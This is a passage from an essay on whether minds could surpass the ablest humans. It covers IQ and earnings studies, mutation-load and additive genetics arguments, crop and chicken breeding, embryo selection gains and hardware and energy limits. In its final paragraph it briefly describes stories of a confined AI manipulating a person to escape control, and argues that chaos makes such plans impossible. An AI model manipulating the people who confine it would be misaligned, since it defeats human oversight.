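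A high test score can also help people even if it reflects no difference in ability. American universities choose students partly by SAT score, and *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes how the study itself helped its participants learn faster. Still, even among children who were all exceptional, a test that took a couple of hours at age twelve predicted who would hold patents twenty years later. That would be surprising if ability stopped mattering at the 99th percentile.

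Other researchers started with successful people and measured their ability. For a 1952 book, the psychologist Anne Roe gave unusually difficult tests to 64 eminent American scientists, including Linus Pauling and B. F. Skinner. According to Hsu, their median scores on the mathematical and verbal parts were both around +4 SD. Converting scores on such a test into population ranks involves a good deal of guesswork. Roe's results also don't show that a very high score makes someone eminent, since about 250,000 people now alive should be at or above +4 SD and very few of them are famous scientists.

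In a Swedish study, cognitive ability seemed to stop mattering among the highest earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched the wages of 59,000 men with their scores on tests taken for military service. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best-paid 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

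The result did not hold in neighbouring Finland or Norway. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö used records on more than 350,000 men in each country and found that scores rose fastest near the top of the earnings range. *IQ matters more at the very top* (Cowen, 2024) reprints their summary. In Finland, 29% of the best-paid 1% had the highest of the nine test grades, a grade meant for only the top 4% of people. Terviö called the difference from Sweden a mystery. His possible explanations include differences in how the two countries count income and in how hard the men tried on the test.

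Even the Swedish plateau would be weak evidence of a limit on useful ability. People become very rich partly through luck and family background, so the highest earners would include many people with ordinary scores even if every extra IQ point raised expected pay. The test also has only nine grades, so the most able person in 25 gets the same top grade as the most able in a million. And pay is an imperfect measure of useful ability, since proving a better theorem seldom pays more than taking a better job in finance.

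### How brains differ

The first premise, that human brains are nearly alike, is true by comparison with other species. Two people's DNA differs at about one place in a thousand, while human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about one in a hundred. But brain size varies considerably between people. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander mentions a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That 450 cc range is not much smaller than the 550 cc gap between the smallest of those brains and a large chimpanzee's.

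But size explains little of the difference in ability between people. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and his colleagues combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of about 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. A study of some 13,600 British adults in 2019 got 0.19. To find the share of the variation in IQ that goes with brain size, we square the correlation:

0.24² ≈ 0.06

Brain size has a correlation of 0.24 with IQ, so it is associated with about 6% of the variation in IQ. A person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would score, on average, about 3.6 points above the mean (0.24 × the 15-point standard deviation of IQ). Men's brains are about a tenth larger than women's, but their average IQs are almost the same. Einstein's brain weighed 1,230 grams, a little less than the average for a man.

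Nobody has found the "small change" that made Einstein's brain better at physics, and the genetic evidence suggests that no single change is responsible. Hsu estimates that about 10,000 gene variants affect intelligence, each very slightly. An engineer who wanted to copy what makes someone highly intelligent would need to know what thousands of these variants do together.

### The broken rocket car

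The weakest step in the argument is inferring that improvements are easy because brains differ only slightly. Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, attacks this step in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015). She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost the same, though some go several hundred miles an hour and others barely move. You are building your own car, which can't yet keep up with the slowest. Because the cars in the yard are so alike, you conclude that once yours reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be as fast as the best.

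The conclusion is wrong because the slow cars are rocket cars with something broken, such as a fuel tank. A mechanic could repair one in an afternoon because it already has nearly all the design that makes the others fast, but turning the first car that can crawl along into a rocket car might take two centuries. Similarly, the most able people may have fewer faults than the rest of us rather than a better design. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet machines matched the abilities of dead people long ago without then quickly surpassing living people.

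She also explains why we should expect faults. Copying errors damage genes in every generation, and natural selection removes the damage only gradually, because people who carry it have slightly fewer children. The damage builds up until selection removes it as fast as new errors arrive. At that point, the share of copies of a gene that are broken is roughly

μ / s

- μ is the fraction of working copies that break in each generation.
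- s is the fraction by which one broken copy reduces the number of children its carrier has.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one gene copy in 100,000 breaks each generation and that people have 1% fewer children for each broken copy they carry. Then one copy in a thousand is broken at any time. If 10,000 genes affect the brain and everyone has two copies of each, the average person has 20 broken copies. By chance, about 95% of people would have between 12 and 29. If each broken copy does a little harm, people's abilities would differ accordingly.

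This calculation doesn't depend on how hard it would be to design a better brain. People would vary by the same amount whether the next improvement were trivial or took a thousand years to find, so the variation isn't evidence for either. But Grace allows that we could learn something about the difficulty of making a small improvement from the harm a typical mutation does, if the two were closely related.

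Grace's reply depends on how much of the variation comes from harmful mutations. Hsu has some evidence that a lot of it does. In his data, two people with low scores tended to differ more in their genes than two people with high scores, as we would expect if there are many ways to damage a brain and few ways to avoid all damage. But these results were unpublished, and he warned that the statistical noise was large. Still, Grace only needs to show that harmful mutations could plausibly account for much of the variation. If they could, we can't infer from the variation that improvements are easy to find.

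A reader objected that computers might quickly become "better instantiations" of whatever design they have. Grace replied that the best AI system of the day is, by definition, the best anyone has managed to build, and that it would be odd if researchers had an excellent design but only broken copies of it. Grace's reply is mostly right, although programmers sometimes discover that a single bug was making a good program perform badly.

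*Two explanations for variation in human abilities* adds that the second premise confuses how fast people learn with how much they have learned. Magnus Carlsen would easily beat a beginner at chess, but he has practised for several hours a day since he was five. The gap between him and someone who had practised as much would be much smaller. The essay attributes the remaining gap to faults, comparing people to a hundred identical machines, each with a different part broken at random. It goes too far in suggesting that nearly everyone could learn what the most able people learn, and it concedes that some people seem unable to learn calculus however hard they try.

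### Crossing the human range

Yudkowsky's line suggests that machines will pass through the human range very quickly. In Alexander's example, a machine that reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. But Grace had found that machines took decades to get from beginner to champion at games such as chess. Alexander thought harmful mutations could explain why people differ, but not why the gap between an average person and Einstein should matter at all when the gap between a mouse and an average person is so much larger. He therefore looked for other explanations.

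One possible explanation Alexander considered for the wide range of human ability at chess was that brains are badly suited to such tasks. He compares them to a $5,000 gaming computer on which a girl's parents allow only Minecraft. To do her homework, she has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks, which is absurdly slow even though the computer is fast. Most chess players may use their brains in a similarly roundabout way, while a few have found a way to use more of the brain's real power. But Alexander noticed that driving ability seemed to vary widely too, even though driving involves recognising and avoiding objects, which brains evolved to do.

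He also considered that a machine might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its overall performance could stay near the human average for years. He accepted that this happens but was surprised that overall performance falls within the human range so often.

Alexander's boldest suggestion is that Hofstadter was right and the human range is enormous. On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's level would need another 45 at the same pace to reach Einstein's. Alexander compares this with the size of animals, since the weights of two blue whales can differ by more than those of an elephant and a bacterium.

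The numbers on his scale are invented, and real measurements don't settle the matter. The encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain with what is typical for its body size, is about 0.5 for a mouse, 2.5 for a chimpanzee and 7.5 for a person. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger by ratio (five times, against three), but the step from chimpanzee to person is larger by subtraction (5, against 2). How long a machine spends in the human range depends on how fast people improve it, which neither brain sizes nor differences between people show.

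Alexander saw a more alarming implication of his suggestion. If evolution made people so much more intelligent than chimpanzees in a few million years, intelligence may be easy to increase once a certain design is in place, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge. This is possible, but it rests on the difference between species, not the differences between people. Also, much of what people can do that chimpanzees can't comes from culture.

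### Whether the ablest people are near a limit

Differences between people give some support to the claim that abler minds could exist. When an ability has a limit that people can reach, many of them reach it. Millions of adults, for example, play noughts and crosses perfectly, and none of them is better than the others. In mathematics, fewer people reach each higher standard, and researchers have found no large group of equally good mathematicians at the top. We would expect to see such a group if the ablest people had reached the limit of what any mind could do.

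The scarcity of people at the top of the ability range doesn't show that the human limit is far above them. Few sprinters come close to the 100-metre world record of 9.58 seconds, yet nobody expects a person to run it in five. A motorcycle can cover the distance faster than any sprinter because it doesn't use legs, and no study of differences between sprinters could have shown that such a machine was possible. Studying differences between people likewise teaches us about variants of one kind of brain, and a machine mind might be of a very different kind.

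Grace's explanation suggests that even human brains could be somewhat abler than the ablest so far. If everyone carries harmful mutations, von Neumann did too, and someone like him with fewer would probably have been abler. Hsu thinks such a person could be as far beyond von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond the rest of us, but that depends on whether the effects of thousands of gene variants would keep adding up in a combination nobody has ever had.

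## Whether human ability could go far beyond the most able people

Hsu believes, based on a short calculation, that someone could surpass von Neumann by as much as von Neumann surpassed the rest of us. He assumes that thousands of gene variants each lower intelligence by a small, fixed amount, and calculates how able a person with none of them would be. This is the only version of the variation argument that quantifies how far human ability could exceed that of the most able people.

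### Hsu's calculation

Suppose 10,000 places in the genome affect intelligence, and at each place 10% of the copies in the population are slightly harmful. Everyone inherits two copies of each place, one from each parent, so a person has 20,000 chances to get a harmful copy.

Average number of harmful copies = 20,000 × 0.1 = 2,000

SD = √(20,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 42.4

Distance from the average to zero = 2,000 / 42.4 ≈ 47 SDs

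A person with no harmful copies would therefore be about 47 genetic SDs above the mean. A genetic SD measures only the variation caused by genes, so it is somewhat smaller than the SD of IQ scores, which also reflects upbringing and chance.

A genius 6 genetic standard deviations above the mean would still carry about 1,745 copies of harmful genetic variants. The chance of inheriting none is about 1 in 10⁹¹⁵, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. If the assumptions behind these estimates hold, nobody has come close to the genetic maximum.

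Hsu's own figures are different. In his 2014 paper, he left out how common the variants are and got about 100 SDs, the square root of 10,000. In a comment under his 2013 blog post *Another species, an evolution beyond man*, he counted one copy of each place instead of two, which gives an average of 1,000 harmful copies, an SD of 30 and a distance of about 33 SDs.

The distance also shrinks if there are fewer variants or if the harmful versions are rarer. It is about 15 SDs with 1,000 variants instead of 10,000, and about 14 SDs with 10,000 variants if the harmful versions have a frequency of 1% instead of 10%. Both distances are more than twice the genius's +6 SDs, so even large errors in these numbers would not change the conclusion that there is room above the most able people. That conclusion is more sensitive to the assumption that the variants' effects add together.

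### Whether the effects keep adding up

A trait is additive if each genetic variant changes it by a fixed amount, regardless of the person's other variants. Within the normal range, intelligence seems to be roughly additive. Identical twins share all their genes, and ordinary siblings share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Hsu gives an IQ correlation of 0.77 for identical twins raised apart and 0.38 for ordinary siblings raised apart, which is almost exactly half, as we would expect from additive effects. Simons, Bullaughey and colleagues (2017), in *A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits*, report that large searches for variants that alter one another's effects have mostly found none.

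Hsu explains why a trait could look additive even if genes interact a great deal inside every brain. If a harmful version of a gene makes up 10% of the copies in a population, only one person in a hundred has two copies of it. Any special effect of having two copies therefore contributes little to the differences between people.

But those differences cover only a small part of the range in the calculation. Nearly everyone would have between 1,870 and 2,130 harmful copies, a span of about an eighth of the distance from 2,130 to zero. A curve that looks straight across that span can still bend sharply at lower counts.

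Researchers could easily miss such a bend. Suppose that ability has a ceiling 10 genetic SDs above the mean (an invented figure), and that removing each harmful copy closes the same small fraction of the remaining gap. A person with no harmful copies would then reach 9.9 SDs instead of 47. But someone with 42 fewer harmful copies than average would gain about 0.95 SDs, close to the full SD in Hsu's model. The bend would account for about 0.5% of the genetic variation in the population, far too little for a twin study to detect.

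The same calculation can be checked against height, which Hsu's data suggested also depends on about 10,000 variants. Men's heights have an SD of about 6 centimetres, most of it genetic, so 47 genetic SDs would add about 2.5 metres and produce a man 4.3 metres tall. With ordinary proportions, he would weigh about 14 times as much as an average man, but his leg bones would have only six times the cross-section. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk and died at 22. So although additive effects describe ordinary differences in height very well, they can't continue all the way to zero harmful copies, and nobody knows where they would stop for intelligence.

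If 60% of the variation in IQ is genetic, 47 genetic SDs correspond to an IQ of about 650. We know what a height of 4.3 metres would mean, but an IQ of 650 doesn't describe any particular ability, because IQ scores rank people against one another and the ranks end near 195. Someone with that score might do a year of von Neumann's work in an afternoon, or might be only a little quicker than he was. We can't tell which, because psychologists have no scale that measures what a mind can do and on which the effects of the genetic variants add up.

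### Variants with several effects

Hsu assumes that natural selection has favoured intelligence for a very long time, so that gene variants that lower it are now mostly rare. If so, replacing them would mostly repair damage and might also improve a person's health.

Simons and colleagues describe a situation in which natural selection favours a value near the middle for many traits, and a variant that affects one trait usually affects others. Variants that delay puberty in girls, for example, also tend to delay the breaking of boys' voices, increase adult height and reduce the risk of baldness. A variant that raises intelligence could therefore be rare because it harms the heart or the immune system. Someone who picked the best variant for intelligence at every place in the genome would collect many variants with harmful effects like these.

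*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay critical of the embryo-screening industry, lists some of the known genetic correlations between IQ and other traits. A genetic correlation measures how far the same variants affect two traits in the same direction. IQ has a genetic correlation of 0.21 with autism and −0.25 with conscientiousness.

Overlaps this weak hardly matter for a small change. Selection that raised intelligence by one genetic standard deviation (SD) would lower conscientiousness by about a quarter of an SD. But if the correlation stayed the same, raising intelligence by 47 SDs would lower conscientiousness by about 12 SDs, putting the person far below anyone who has ever lived.

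Selection could avoid some of this by favouring variants that raise intelligence and have no other effects, but the gain would be smaller. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, calculate that selecting for several unrelated traits at once divides the gain in each by the square root of the number of traits. Giving equal weight to four such traits, such as intelligence and three aspects of health, would halve the gain in intelligence.

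### A century of breeding maize and chickens

Plant and animal breeders have tested whether selection can take a trait far outside its original range. In 1896, researchers in Illinois began breeding maize for more or less oil and protein in the kernel. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives the results after 100 generations:

| | Starting population | Selected for more | Selected for less |
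|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 4–6% | 20% | 1% |
| Protein | 8–12% | 32% | 4% |

James Crow, a geneticist whom Hsu quotes, put the gap between the high-oil and low-oil lines at about 32 times the original standard deviation (SD). Roughly 25 of those SDs come from the rise in the high line, and the rest from the fall in the low one. Hsu says in his blog post that breeders moved maize by 30 SDs, which is closer to the gap between the lines than to the change in either one.

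This is still an enormous change. According to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, at least 50 places in the genome contributed to the difference in oil, and none accounted for more than 2% of it. The high-oil lines were still responding to selection after 100 generations. But new mutations may have supplied some of the later gains, whereas Hsu's calculation uses only variants that people already carry.

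The low lines did stop declining, because oil content can't fall below zero and a seed with too little protein may not grow. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* reports that when researchers reversed selection in the low lines after 48 generations, oil and protein rose again quickly. The lines still had plenty of genetic variation, so a trait can reach a physical limit long before selection uses up that variation.

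In 1957, researchers in Virginia crossed seven lines of White Plymouth Rock chickens and began selecting their descendants for high or low weight at 56 days old. At that age, the founding males weighed 878 grams and the females 708 grams, according to *Haplotype Purging after Relaxation of Selection in Lines of Chickens*. *Standing genetic variation as a major contributor to adaptation* reports that by the fortieth generation, the heavy birds averaged 1,412 grams and the light ones 170 grams.

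The researchers selected only for weight, but they also changed the birds' appetites. *Proviral integrations and expression of endogenous Avian leucosis virus* reports that the heavy birds eat compulsively, so their keepers ration their food from 56 days old to prevent illness from obesity. Some of the light birds have almost no appetite, and between 2% and 20% die in their first weeks because they never start eating. Karavani and colleagues note that breeding for growth and production has also caused serious health problems in dairy cattle and commercial broiler chickens.

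These experiments support Hsu's claim that a population has the genetic variation to produce individuals far outside its present range. It would be surprising if human intelligence were the one trait that had already reached its limit. But the amount of oil in a kernel is much simpler than the ability to reason. Egg-laying may be a better comparison, because it requires many organs to work together. Hsu points out that wild hens lay about one egg a month and farm hens almost one a day. A hen takes roughly 25 hours to form an egg, though, so breeders will not reach two a day by the same means.

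### Choosing among embryos

Nobody could carry out a century of such breeding on people. The closest option now available is to create several embryos from one couple by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test their DNA and implant the one with the highest polygenic score. A polygenic score is a prediction made by adding up the effects of many thousands of genetic variants, as estimated in studies that compared people's DNA with their test results.

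The average gain over picking an embryo at random is:

Gain = z × SD × r × √½

- z is the expected lead of the best of n random draws from a bell curve, in SDs. For ten draws it is 1.54.
- SD is 15 points for IQ.
- r is the correlation between the score and the trait. A score that explains 16% of the variance has r = √0.16 = 0.4.
- √½, about 0.71, allows for the fact that siblings vary less than strangers. The variance of the score among one couple's embryos is half the variance in the population.

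For ten embryos, this gives 1.54 × 15 × 0.4 × 0.71 ≈ 6.5 IQ points. Adding more embryos soon stops helping much:

| Number of embryos | Gain if the score explains 4.3% | Gain if the score explains 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
| 5 | 2.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 5.5 points | 10.6 points |
| 1,000 | 7.1 points | 13.8 points |

Karavani and colleagues used a genetic score that explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ. They randomly paired the genomes of young Greek men on a computer and simulated the embryos each pair would produce. The embryo with the best score had a predicted IQ about 3 points above the average embryo's when there were ten to choose from, and about 2.5 points above it with five, the usual number from one round of IVF.

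These are averages, and a single child could turn out very differently. Karavani and colleagues considered parents of average IQ choosing among ten embryos, using a score that explained 15% of the variation in IQ. They estimated the child would have an IQ of about 106, with a 95% range from 88 to 125 and a one in four chance of being below the population average. Even this range is optimistic, since it assumes that the score and the parents' own IQs together capture everything that genes contribute.

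They also checked their method on height in 28 real families with up to 20 grown-up children each. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five.

Genetic scores for intelligence have improved since then. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) describes one that explained 16.4% of the variance in results on a short reasoning test. The researchers tested the score on 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They work for a company that sells embryo selection. A RiotIQ forum post about the paper identifies the company as Herasight.

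Among unrelated people, part of a genetic score's predictive power comes from family background, because parents with favourable variants also tend to provide favourable homes. This part doesn't help in choosing between embryos from one couple, because they would grow up in the same home. In the company's data, the correlation was 0.41 across the population but 0.36 between siblings. Using the sibling figure lowers the estimated gain from ten embryos from 6.5 points to about 5.8.

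The other correction, for random error in the reasoning test, raises the estimate. The test had only 13 questions, and people who took it twice often got different results. Such errors make the link between genes and ability look weaker than it is. After adjusting for them, the researchers put the correlation between siblings at 0.46, which would make the gain about 7.4 points. The adjustment is standard, but it assumes that the genetic score predicts the ability behind the test as well as it predicts test results.

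The company did not publish its full method, so nobody else can verify the 16.4%. But the researchers repeated their analysis with a weaker score built from public data and reached similar conclusions. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, had found a larger drop between siblings than the company did, which would reduce the gain.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* reaches a less enthusiastic conclusion from nearly the same figures. It assumes that the best possible score of the current type would explain 14% of the variance in IQ within families. Choosing from ten embryos would then add at most about 6 points, compared with 3.5 using the scores available when the essay appeared. The company's uncorrected result implies a similar gain of 5.8 points, so the disagreement about the size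 of the gain is mainly over the correction for errors in the test. The essay adds that the same person's IQ score typically differs by 8 points between two tests a month apart.

The company's researchers also looked for harmful side effects among American children aged nine and ten. Children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder and, if anything, slightly fewer autistic traits, despite the genetic correlation between IQ and autism. That is reassuring for gains of a few points, though many disorders appear only at later ages.

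In practice, the gain would often be smaller. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by the group behind the 2019 study, notes that older women produce fewer embryos, that some apparently healthy embryos never lead to a birth, and that the scores work less well for people without European ancestry. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that fertility clinics do not offer the procedure as standard care and that professional societies do not consider it ready.

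In 2014 Hsu wrote that choosing among about ten embryos could raise a child's expected IQ by 15 points, or one SD. He assumed a genetic score that explained 60–70% of the variance in IQ, for which the formula gives about 13 points, and he thought such scores might arrive within a decade. Twelve years later, the company's score explains about a quarter as much. The shortfall shows that no one is close to being able to identify the 10,000 variants in his calculation, let alone change them. It doesn't refute his additive model, because many of the relevant variants may be too rare for existing studies to find.

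### Selecting again and again

Maize and chickens changed so much because breeders repeated the selection every generation. A human generation takes about 25 years. Shulman and Bostrom looked at a way around this delay in a 2014 paper on embryo selection. *New Paper*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes their abstract and calls the method iterated embryo selection. MIRI had first described the method in 2009.

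Scientists would test a batch of embryos, take cells from the best ones and turn those cells into eggs and sperm. They would combine these to make a new batch of embryos and repeat the process, so many generations of selection could happen in a laboratory before any child was born. The method depends on making working human eggs and sperm from stem cells. In 2019, Karavani and colleagues judged this technique to be nowhere near ready for use in human reproduction.

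Shulman and Bostrom thought that ordinary embryo selection would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years, but that adding repeated rounds of selection could make very large changes possible. Karavani and colleagues point out that Shulman and Bostrom's calculations assumed a genetic score that captured everything heritable about intelligence. If half the variance in IQ is heritable, using such a score to choose the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 points. If every round did as well as the first, ten rounds would add 115 points, or 65 with a score that explains 16% of the variance.

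Later rounds would almost certainly do worse. Each round uses up some of the variation that the score can detect and makes the embryos' genomes less like those of the people whose data researchers used to calculate the score. The Illinois breeders could correct for this because they measured the oil in the kernels every year. Iterated selection has no such check, because researchers can't measure an embryo's intelligence. If the effects of the variants stopped adding up after the third round, or started to cause disease, the scores would keep rising and nobody would find out until children born from the embryos had grown up.

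A few rounds might still produce people somewhat more able than anyone so far, especially if the first embryos came from very able parents. This claim is much smaller than Hsu's 100 SDs and much better supported. It requires the effects to keep adding up for only a few SDs beyond the most able people, and breeders have shifted several traits in other species much further than that.

### From better brains to machines

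If the most able people are still well short of what human genes could produce, the best human performance so far isn't a limit on biological minds, and there is even less reason to treat it as a limit on machines. But the calculation doesn't help anyone design a machine that exceeds it. The Illinois breeders roughly quadrupled the oil in maize without knowing how a kernel makes oil, and someone could breed or select for intelligence without learning how a brain reasons. Hsu says he hopes to predict ability from DNA, not to uncover all the secrets of how the brain works.

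He sums up his view of biology as "linear combinations of nonlinear gadgets". People's brains share the same complicated mechanisms, and most of the genetic differences between people, including his 10,000 variants, are small adjustments to those mechanisms. Like repairs to Grace's rocket cars, these adjustments are useful only to someone who already has the basic design. An engineer without it has to invent the mechanisms.

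## How much room there is above the brain, and where extra intelligence stops helping

Someone who had built a machine as able as a person could get more out of it without a new design, by running it faster, enlarging it, adding memory or making copies. This case for minds above ours starts from the brain's materials, which are slow and hard to extend compared with the ones engineers use. It doesn't depend on how much people differ from one another. Chalmers thinks human processing is unlikely to be close to the limits of what physics allows.

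### Speed, size and copies

| | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | up to about 120 metres a second | about 200 million metres a second in glass fibre |
| Switching rate | a neuron fires at most about 1,000 times a second | a transistor switches billions of times a second |
| Size | about 1.4 litres, inside a skull | a building or larger |
| Memory | about four new items in mind at once, and memories fade | exact storage that engineers can extend |
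| Copying | a new expert needs decades of upbringing and training | a copy takes minutes or hours |

These figures compare individual components, not whole minds. A neuron does much more than a transistor, and a computer needs about a million operations a second to simulate a neuron realistically. A brain emulation on poor hardware might therefore run slower than the original brain, even if each transistor were millions of times faster than a neuron.

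If engineers got a human-level machine to run 1,000 times as fast as a person, it would do a year's thinking in about 8 hours and 46 minutes. It would get through a forty-year career in less than 15 days.

Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so he would not call this machine more intelligent than a person. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever reach a human insight. Presumably it wouldn't. If Deutsch is right that people can understand anything, we are unlike the dog, and a better mind could add only speed and memory. Even if he is wrong, a mathematician who could try a year's worth of approaches in a working day would prove theorems that her equally clever colleagues never reached.

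The faster a machine runs, the smaller it has to be to keep signal delays from holding it back. Many of the brain's long fibres carry signals at about 10 metres a second, so a signal takes a hundredth of a second to travel 10 centimetres. Light in a glass fibre covers 2,000 kilometres in that time, so a machine could stretch roughly from London to Kyiv with delays no longer than the brain's. A machine that ran 1,000 times as fast as a brain would need delays 1,000 times shorter, which would limit it to 2 kilometres across, and one that ran a million times as fast would be limited to 2 metres.

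Copying matters most for skills that take long to learn. A surgeon's skill dies with her, whereas an owner could copy a program with the same skill onto every suitable computer. But some work has to happen in order, and extra workers don't shorten that part. The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave the rule in 1967:

Speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

- s is the share of the job that has to happen in sequence.
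- n is the number of workers or copies.

If 5% of a job is sequential, a thousand copies of a machine mind finish it about 19.6 times as fast as one, and no number of copies could make it 20 times as fast. Identical copies also make the same mistakes, so an answer that a thousand of them agree on may be no more reliable than an answer from one.

### The energy that computing needs

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit of information. A bit that may be either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. The laws of thermodynamics require the surroundings to make up for that loss by gaining heat:

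E = kT ln 2

- E is the minimum energy per erased bit, in joules.
- k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree.
- T is the temperature in degrees above absolute zero, about 310 for a human body.
- ln 2 is about 0.69.

At body temperature, each erasure costs at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second:

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second

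The middle estimate of the brain's computing speed was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that speed, the brain seems to use seven million times as much energy as it needs to.

The two numbers count different things, so dividing them doesn't measure waste. An ordinary chip erases hundreds or thousands of bits when it multiplies two numbers, and nobody knows how many bits a brain erases. Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computation that erased nothing could in principle use less energy than any fixed minimum, so Landauer's limit is not a limit on thinking as such. But a switch that ran on the minimum energy would be slow, and heat would often flip it. The brain also needs energy to move signals and keep its cells alive, which the formula leaves out.

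People who have studied these energy requirements disagree about how much room is left. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that each operation at a synapse gives off more than a million times the minimum heat. He concluded that physics would allow a brain a million times as fast as ours without making it smaller or cooler. In 2022 the programmer Jacob Cannell argued on the forum LessWrong that the brain is close to the practical limit for energy. He pointed out that a reliable bit takes much more energy than the minimum, that one signal at a synapse is equivalent to many bit operations, and that wires use energy too.

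At the earlier figure of 10¹⁴ synaptic signals a second, 20 watts gives each signal enough energy for about 70 million erasures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reliable bit operation takes 50 times the minimum energy and that each signal does the work of 1,000 such operations. Together, these corrections reduce the apparent waste from a factor of 70 million to 1,400, before we count any wiring.

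Cannell's critics replied that his cost for wiring applies to thin electrical wires and is not a law of physics. Optical fibre, for example, carries a bit across a city using much less energy per metre. William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated in 2021 that the human cortex spends only about 0.1 watts on computing and 35 times as much on communication. This supports Cannell's emphasis on wiring, but they also found that a neuron's computing takes about a hundred million times the lowest possible energy. Physics seems to leave a great deal of room for improvement, though apparently nobody knows how much of it engineers could use.

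The dispute matters less than it may seem, because a machine can use more power than the brain's 20 watts. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip draws up to 1,400 watts. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about 28 times as many per watt as the chip. At the lowest estimate, 10¹³, the chip is already more efficient. Under either estimate, a company that wants a more capable machine can buy more electricity, whereas a person can't double their thinking speed by eating twice as much.

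### Why brains are not larger

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. A baby's head is already large enough to make birth dangerous. These two constraints alone could have stopped evolution from enlarging the brain further, even if a larger one would have worked better.

Size also causes problems inside the brain. As mammals' brains get larger, the fibres that connect distant regions take up a growing share of the space. Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski found in 2000 that the volume of this wiring grows roughly as the 1.23 power of the volume of grey matter, which contains the cell bodies. Ten times as much grey matter therefore needs about 17 times as much wiring. Signals also have further to travel, and to carry them twice as fast, an insulated nerve fibre must be about twice as thick. It then takes up about four times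 the volume, which pushes everything else further apart.

Smaller neurons would save space, but there is also a limit to how thin their fibres can be. A nerve fibre fires when tiny channels in its wall open, and these sometimes open by chance. In a fibre thinner than about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, one chance opening can set off a false signal.

A large brain also doesn't guarantee intelligence. An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as ours and has about three times as many neurons. But nearly all of those neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and the elephant's cerebral cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours.

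Food and childbirth don't limit machines. Noise and distance still do, because very small transistors leak current and no signal can travel faster than light, but machines start with much faster parts than brains have. Designers also have to remove the heat, which they can do with pumps and chilled water. The limits on brains are therefore very weak evidence about machines, though they are good evidence that a person with a head twice the size might not be much cleverer.

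### Tasks with a ceiling

A better mind is no use for a task that people already do perfectly. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, and no machine could do better against either of them. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced a computer proof that draughts is also a draw when both sides play perfectly. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, had lost only a handful of games in more than forty years, so he must have been close to perfect play.

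Chess has more room. Scott Alexander's post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) measures the room by handicaps. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, giving the human an extra pawn would have reversed the result. Computers can now give away the equivalent of about 2.4 pawns, and they may still be improving. Before 1997, nobody could have worked out how much room there was from the games of human champions.

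Other tasks have a ceiling because the world is unpredictable. Jeffrey Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that some important facts about the future are beyond any mind, however intelligent. The reason is chaos, which also limits weather forecasts. His example is pinball, in which, as *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* recounts, the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk:

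Error after n bounces = starting error × 5ⁿ

Suppose someone knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, or 10⁻¹⁰ metres. After 12 bounces the error is about 2.4 centimetres, nearly the width of the ball, and nobody can predict which disk it will hit next. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only four bounces. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle also prevents anyone from knowing both the position and the speed of an object exactly, so better instruments can't eliminate the error.

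This argument rules out some of the cleverness people attribute to imaginary machines. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes stories in which a confined AI makes someone use a slightly different tone of voice, and so sets off a chain of events that no person could have followed. If some facts about human brains are also unpredictable at any level of intelligence, as the paper suggests, no machine could plan such a chain.

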